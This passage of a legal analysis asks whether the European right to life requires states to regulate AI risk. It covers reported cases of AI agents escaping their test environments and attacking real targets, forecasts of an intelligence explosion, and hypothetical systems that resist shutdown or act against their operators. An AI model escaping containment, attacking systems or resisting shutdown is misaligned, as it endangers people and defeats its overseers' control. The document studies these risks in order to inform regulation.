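The main objection is that a company may be unable to contain a model it has not released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time. The configurations that attacked real targets during AISI's tests were not commercially available either, according to SecurityBrief UK. If such systems keep escaping their test environments, another escape is a real possibility for as long as the developer runs them.

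That is persuasive about the risk of escape but much less so about the risk of death. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of escaping in a given year, and one escape in a hundred kills somebody. The chance of a death is then 0.1% over the year, a fiftieth of Melanie Rabone's risk when she left the hospital. These figures are invented, but they show how a harm that needs several unlikely steps soon becomes remote. An escape that reached hospital equipment would raise the estimate and give officials a particular danger to deal with.

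The framework duty fits this case better because it does not require anyone to foresee a particular attack. The Court has not decided whether developing a powerful AI system is a dangerous activity, but a developer's decision to give its own product the highest danger rating is strong evidence that it is. If the Court ruled that it is, Britain would need rules on how companies secure and operate such systems, and a body with the power to enforce them. Voluntary testing might not be enough, since a company can withhold its model.

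The government could defend voluntary testing as within its margin of appreciation. It could point to the additional £120 million it has promised AISI, which The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports, and argue that a premature law might regulate the wrong things. That defence would carry some weight while the technology is changing so fast, but it would weaken each time a system attacked somebody during a test. A more practical obstacle is that no one is more exposed to this danger than anyone else, so the state might be in breach of the framework duty without any individual being able to complain before people died.

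The duty of diligence in Kotilainen might require earlier action. The developer's rating is at least as concrete as the student's videos, and requiring the company to keep the model off the internet during tests would be a far lighter burden than banning it. But the Court has applied that duty only to firearms, and British officials, unlike the Finnish police, would have to ask the company to agree. Some developers do take precautions voluntarily. WSOC-TV reports that on 30 November Anthropic said it was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, but the company itself decided whether to delay and for how long.

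## Whether the test reaches the general risk of AI catastrophe

People who fear an AI catastrophe often have no particular model, attacker or date in mind. They say that companies are trying to build systems far more capable than today's, that such systems could kill everyone, and that governments must act now because they may get no later chance. By December 2025, the European Court of Human Rights had not ruled on any claim like this about diffuse catastrophic AI risk. That month one of its judges, Arnfinn Bårdsen, wrote in *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that none of the court's key judgments on digital technology concerned AI as such. He expected AI cases to reach the court only after states had adopted and applied their own rules.

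### What the forecasts measure

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most prominent recent warnings. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. An intelligence explosion would happen if AI systems took over the research that improves AI, so that years of progress took months or less. The paper cites Anthropic's estimate that AI did 1% of the company's research work largely on its own, under loose human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% in August.

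Whether automation would lead to an explosion depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues represent the returns to research effort as *r*. If *r* is below 1, progress fades even after full automation, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Estimates from three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed the work, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, because a shortage of computing power or data could slow the process. They warn that a loss of control could, "at the extreme", lead to human extinction, but they call the possible impacts uncertain and give no probability of catastrophe in their main text.

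Other forecasts are more definite about dates. In *Automating AI Research*, published in May, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update in November 2026 whose title, as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), places the intelligence explosion in 2027. By contrast, the philosopher Ord (2026) calculates in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because each cycle of improvement would have to become almost instantaneous. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that experts disagree on whether progress will speed up or level off. New data may not settle this, because the two sides make different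 assumptions about how research works.

All these forecasts are about the automation of AI research, not about when anyone will die. Suppose two people both accept Clark's 60%, but one thinks a system that automates AI research would bring a 5% chance of mass death and the other thinks 0.1%. Their estimates of catastrophe are then 3% and 0.06%, a fifty-fold difference.

Surveys ask about catastrophe more directly, but lawyers should read them carefully. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports that more than a third of researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher. But its footnote cites two separate surveys, so the two answers may have come from different researchers. In the second survey, by the research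 group AI Impacts, the median answer was 5%. Many researchers also declined to take part, and those worried about the subject may have been more willing to reply.

Governments also have the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio led and the British government published. Chan and colleagues cite it to show that nobody yet knows how to use AI systems reliably to oversee other AI systems. That is good evidence of an unsolved technical problem, but a court cannot learn from it how likely the problem is to kill people.

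### The test applied to the general claim

Applicants could easily show that a government had heard the warnings. In September 2023 the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the United Nations that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But a government can know about a warning without knowing how far to believe it. In Kurt the Court required the police to make inquiries, and a government could likewise ask AI companies for information. Chan and colleagues think much of the data on how fast AI is automating research exists only inside those companies. Officials who obtained it would learn more about the pace of progress, but if CSET is right, they might still not be able to predict the outcome.

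They would then have to decide whether the risk was real. It is not fanciful, since some of the people who build these systems take it seriously. But the Court now describes the threat it requires under Article 2 as "sufficiently ascertainable", as well as serious and genuine. In Rabone, the expert psychiatrists agreed that a competent colleague would have seen a need for protection. AI researchers have no comparable agreement, and nobody can check their estimates against past cases. Their disagreement makes it hard to say that officials ought to have recognised a real risk to life, though it does not prove that the danger is small.

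The claim is weakest on immediacy. Under Rabone, a risk that will arise only later is not immediate. Today's systems have broken into computers, but the warnings about extinction mostly concern more capable systems that nobody has built yet. The best reply is Judge Pinto de Albuquerque's point about domestic violence, that a state which waits until a risk is immediate may act too late. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about an intelligence explosion, which could outpace normal policymaking. In Kurt, however, the Grand Chamber heard the domestic violence argument and kept the word "immediate", though it relaxed the word's meaning for cases where a known person had already been violent.

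The lack of an identifiable victim may matter less than it seems. In Mastromatteo the Court extended the test to the public at large, and keeping the prisoner M.R. in his cell would have protected everyone he might have met. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so a measure aimed at them could also protect everyone. But the authorities in Mastromatteo knew which prisoner they were releasing. Applicants who identify a dangerous company or model strengthen their case, but their claim is then no longer about AI in general. If they identify only an industry, they are in a similar position to the relatives in Gardner, who could not establish a duty to protect care-home residents as a group from the pandemic.

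Finally, a court would have to identify a reasonable measure that the government had failed to take. Without knowing how the disaster would happen, officials cannot say whether they should stockpile vaccines, disconnect power stations or inspect data centres. Stopping all advanced AI development in one European country would be a heavy burden and might have little effect, since most of the leading developers are elsewhere. Requiring companies to report on their research would be a light burden, but reports alone do not stop a system that its makers cannot control. The operational duty therefore does not seem to reach the general claim. It could later reach a more specific claim if officials learned of a system with the relevant abilities and of signs that it was acting against its operators.

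### The argument from precaution

Druzin and colleagues make the fullest argument that states already have a duty to address extinction risk from AI. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, which the Court drew on in Tătar. They argue that precaution is now a general principle of international law, and that states must therefore regulate AI even though scientists disagree about how dangerous it is.

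They quote the Osman test's requirement of a real and immediate risk, call this approach "restrictive", and object that it would make human rights law less useful against grave but uncertain dangers. That is a reason to want a different rule, but it does not prove that the Court has adopted one. They never ask whether the risk of an AI catastrophe would be real or immediate in the Court's sense, and instead turn to authorities that they think have moved beyond the test.

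Their best authority is the 2019 guidance on the right to life from the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The committee asks states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and says that they can be in breach even if nobody dies. It also endorses a precautionary approach to environmental damage and climate change. This wording suits AI much better than the Osman test does. All 46 members of the Council of Europe have ratified the Covenant, but the committee's findings do not bind the Strasbourg Court, and Britain has not agreed to let individuals complain to the committee.

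The committee has also been more cautious in practice than Druzin and colleagues suggest. *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) concerned Pacific islanders whose homes the sea could make uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues cite it as evidence that a threat need not be imminent, but the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because those years gave Australia time to act. It did find violations of the islanders' rights to home life and culture.

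The European judgments they cite are weaker support still. They say that the Court has recognised a duty to protect life from dangerous activities whose threat had "yet to materialize", and give a rubbish tip and a reservoir as examples. But those cases reached the Court after an explosion at the tip and a flood below the reservoir. Tătar, their main European authority on precaution, concerned Article 8 and also followed an accident. They cite the Mühleberg reactor case to illustrate the restrictive approach, although the Court decided it under Article 6. They also think a state is clearly responsible for AI threats that start on its territory and harm people abroad, but Duarte Agostinho makes this doubtful.

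Druzin and colleagues' strongest point is about timing. Yuval Shany, the lead author of the committee's guidance, said that states cannot protect life by intervening at the last minute and must deal with the causes of a threat. This is persuasive, but dealing with causes is the purpose of the framework duty. Druzin and colleagues take their list of what states should regulate (licensing, operation, security and supervision) from the Tyrnauz mudslide judgment, which sets out that duty. A state can have a duty to regulate AI without a real and immediate risk to anyone, so their conclusion may be right even though they don't overcome the Osman test.

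Critics of precaution object that it discounts benefits. The law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, would postpone regulation of existential risk until regulators know more, because the benefits of AI are certain and the danger is not. In response, Druzin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. His exception is a good reason to let states regulate early, but it does not oblige them to. Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge a weaker reading of the principle that only permits restrictions.

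They go further and propose that developers should prove their products safe, and that governments should keep AI off the market until they fully understand its possible harms. They concede that reversing the burden of proof this way does not yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse it in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills. In Hardy, the Strasbourg judges accepted the gas terminals even though nobody had data on every danger, so they probably would not require a full understanding of AI.

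Other writers connect AI with the right to life without settling how likely or how close the danger must be. Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, says AI poses both immediate and long-term risks to human rights and calls for governance consistent with international norms. The Council of Europe guide to AI and the Convention tells states to assess "foreseeable risks", a phrase that could cover both a faulty medical device and human extinction.

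### Where climate and pollution law help, and where they do not

An applicant could reply that the Court has already adapted its rules to a danger that threatens whole populations. In KlimaSeniorinnen, it said that a "real and imminent" risk under Article 2 must have an element of "material and temporal proximity". A commentary in the Cambridge International Law Journal calls this a shift towards a standard of reasonable risk. That seems overstated, because the Court was explaining the existing phrase, and requiring closeness in time still excludes distant harms. The commentary itself says that anticipated threats do not easily meet the test.

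AI is in some ways an easier case than climate change. *In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations* (Stoyanova, 2025) explains how the judges in KlimaSeniorinnen distinguished climate change from ordinary pollution. Greenhouse gases cause harm through a complicated chain of events. They come from countless sources in every part of society, so a government cannot solve the problem at one installation. Individuals must also share the burden of reducing emissions. By contrast, a handful of companies train the most powerful AI systems in large data centres that governments can find. A state with such a company on its territory could impose safety measures at the source, as it could with a chemical plant, without asking the whole population to change how it lives.

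The comparison with climate change fails because its harm has already begun. The climate is warming, heatwaves are killing people, and scientists can estimate how much worse they will become. The International AI Safety Report resembles the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in form, but it contains no comparable measurements of deaths from loss of control because no such deaths have occurred. The Court softened the requirement of imminence under Article 6 for future harm that was highly probable or virtually certain, and very few experts describe extinction from AI that way.

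In Cannavacciuolo, the case about waste dumping near Naples, the Court held Italy responsible even though scientists could not say exactly how the pollution affected each resident's health. But the waste was already in the ground and people were living near it, so only the effects of the exposure were in doubt. The general AI risk is different because it is uncertain whether anyone will ever be exposed.

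Climate law also gives judges something to measure. States had promised in a treaty to reduce emissions, and the Court could criticise Switzerland for failing to quantify its emissions limits. No treaty caps AI risk, and states have no agreed unit for reporting it. A court could order a government to state how much carbon the country will emit by 2030, but it could not order a government to state how likely an AI system is to escape human control unless it accepted some experts' estimate that others would reject.

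### A 1% chance of universal death

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within the next ten years, and that the risk is the same each year. Each person's chance of dying this way is then about 1 in 1,000 a year. In a country of 60 million people, the expected number of deaths over the decade is 600,000, although the actual number would almost certainly be either zero or 60 million.

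The hypothetical AI risk, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that kills everyone, is very large by the standards of safety regulation. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, treats 1 in 10,000 a year as the limit of tolerable risk of death for members of the public who bear it for the good of society. The AI risk is ten times that limit. Under the regulator's guidance, an accident that kills 50 or more people is also intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, and the AI risk is five times that limit. A chemical plant with risks this high would normally have to reduce them or shut down.

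In Rabone, Melanie Rabone's chance of suicide was about 5% when she left hospital for two days. The risk over the decade in this example is a fifth of that, but over any particular two days each person's chance of dying in the AI catastrophe is only about 1 in 180,000, roughly nine thousand times lower than hers. Which comparison is fair depends on how long a risk may last and still be immediate. The Supreme Court had no reason to decide that in Rabone, which concerned only two days' leave.

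These limits do not bind a court applying Article 2. The regulator uses them to judge activities whose accidents engineers can study in advance, and it can insist on improvements before anything goes wrong. Under the Osman test, a court decides whether officials failed to respond to a danger that called for action at the time. A steady risk may justify strict regulation without giving officials an urgent reason to intervene on a given day. If the risk becomes concentrated, for example because one company is about to release a system that has resisted being shut down, both the regulator's limits and the Osman test may require action.

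The example also assumes a chance of catastrophe that nobody has established. If the true chance were 0.01% over ten years, each person's risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the regulator's limit. Reasonable experts could defend either this figure or the one in the example.

Under the Osman test, the number of lives at stake cannot make up for a low or unknown probability, though supporters of a duty may argue that it should. On their view, a 1 in a million chance of killing all 60 million people in a country would count as much as a certainty of killing 60. But the test concerns the risk to the lives of the people it protects, and each person faces the same 1 in a million chance whether or not everyone else dies too. If the number of lives alone were enough, any story about the end of the world with a tiny chance of being true would oblige the state to act, and officials would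 have no way to choose between stories that would justify opposite measures. One group might demand a ban on advanced AI, and another might insist that only advanced AI could prevent a deadly pandemic.

The size of a possible disaster still affects how much a state must do, as it did in Tagayeva. Under the framework duty, the Court expects regulation to reflect how many people an activity could kill. A factory that could poison a city needs stricter rules than one that could injure a single worker, even if an accident is equally unlikely at both. Once a state had evidence that an activity was dangerous, the possibility of human extinction would justify more care than almost any other hazard.

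### What the framework duty would ask for

The framework duty avoids most of these difficulties because it does not depend on a forecast of extinction. AI may put life at stake if it can help attackers shut down hospitals or make a pathogen, and a government can regulate it for those reasons. Measures that keep AI systems within their operators' control, or stop thieves from copying them, would also reduce the less certain risk of extinction. Applicants would therefore be wise to rely on the nearer dangers and use the possibility of extinction to argue for greater care.

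A state would first have to assess the danger. According to its guide, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI requires the states that join it to identify and reduce risks to human rights before and during a system's use. For the most capable systems, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies give governments and independent auditors standard figures on how much of their research AI performs, how they supervise it, and what incidents have occurred. They find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI or do not specify what to report. A state that never asked for such information could hardly claim later that it could not have seen the danger.

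The framework would also have to license or oversee the activity. The case law on dangerous activities mentions licensing, but states have some choice of means, and an inspectorate might be enough without a licence for every model. Chan and colleagues propose that independent evaluators examine systems before companies use them internally, and that auditors could work inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. They also suggest testing some systems on computers with no connection to the outside world. Assessing only the finished product would miss dangers that arise during training. A sensible framework would cover the largest developers and exempt small firms, which would also keep the burden proportionate.

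Such rules need enforcement. Croatia lost Smiljanić because its authorities hardly enforced its traffic laws, which were adequate. An AI regulator that received incident reports and did nothing, or lacked the staff to read them, would put its government in a similar position. Chan and colleagues want officials to prepare ways to pause particular research and to write emergency plans for a loss of control. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one, so the framework would need safeguards against this.

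The public would also be entitled to information, as the residents of Tyrnauz were. A government could publish what its tests found and what it had required companies to change. It should withhold any instructions a model gave for making a toxin, and details that would help thieves copy the model, because publishing them would endanger the people the information is supposed to protect. The need to withhold such details would not justify keeping everything secret.

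The duty would probably not require a government to ban or pause advanced AI. In Athanassoglou the Court left the decision to use nuclear power to each state's democratic process, and it would have more reason to leave the decision on AI to states because the technology's risks and benefits are so disputed. A government could pause advanced AI if it had a legal basis and respected the companies' rights, and the precautionary principle would help it defend that choice.

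### How closely a court would look

The first obstacle is who could bring the case, because no individual is specially exposed to a general AI catastrophe. In KlimaSeniorinnen the Court let an association sue because of the special nature of climate change. Stoyanova thinks this approach could affect other areas where harm has many causes. But the Court later declined to extend it to associations in the Naples waste case, so AI campaigners would have to explain why they should get the exception.

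The nuclear cases suggested that relatives could sue after a fatal accident. They could also sue after an AI attack that killed a thousand people, but not after human extinction. Druzin and colleagues recognise that investigating and prosecuting those responsible would be pointless if AI had ended humanity, but that a smaller attack would require both. The protection of Article 2 therefore depends more on what courts will do beforehand as the scale of the disaster increases.

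If a case got past that obstacle, a court would probably review the state's choices as lightly as in Hardy. Stoyanova argues that the duties remained abstract even in KlimaSeniorinnen, where the applicants won. The judges said that a missing measure must have a real prospect of helping and that the burden on the state must not be disproportionate, but in her view they did not return to either standard when they decided whether Switzerland had complied. Judges in an AI case would have less science to rely on and no equivalent of an emissions target to enforce.

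Courts could review some failures more strictly. A court can find that a government has no regulator with legal powers, has ignored its own safety law, or has never assessed systems that developers themselves call dangerous, without deciding whether AI could cause extinction. Turkey lost in Taşkın because officials disobeyed a court, and the judges did not have to decide how dangerous cyanide was. The Council of Europe guide adds that a state claiming a pioneering role in a new technology bears special responsibility for balancing its benefits against protected rights. The Court said this in 2008 about the state's own intrusion on privacy, when Britain kept DNA and fingerprints from people without convictions. The principle would still be awkward for a government that presents its country as a leader in AI but leaves the companies to supervise themselves.

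The Court could expect more of states as other governments act. Bårdsen expects it to consider any emerging consensus in national and international law when it develops its approach to AI. If most European states required independent testing, a state that didn't would find its inaction harder to defend. This process may be too slow if the shortest forecasts are right. The Osman judgment came more than ten years after the shooting, and an applicant who started in a national court in 2027 would be unlikely to have a Strasbourg judgment by the end of 2028.
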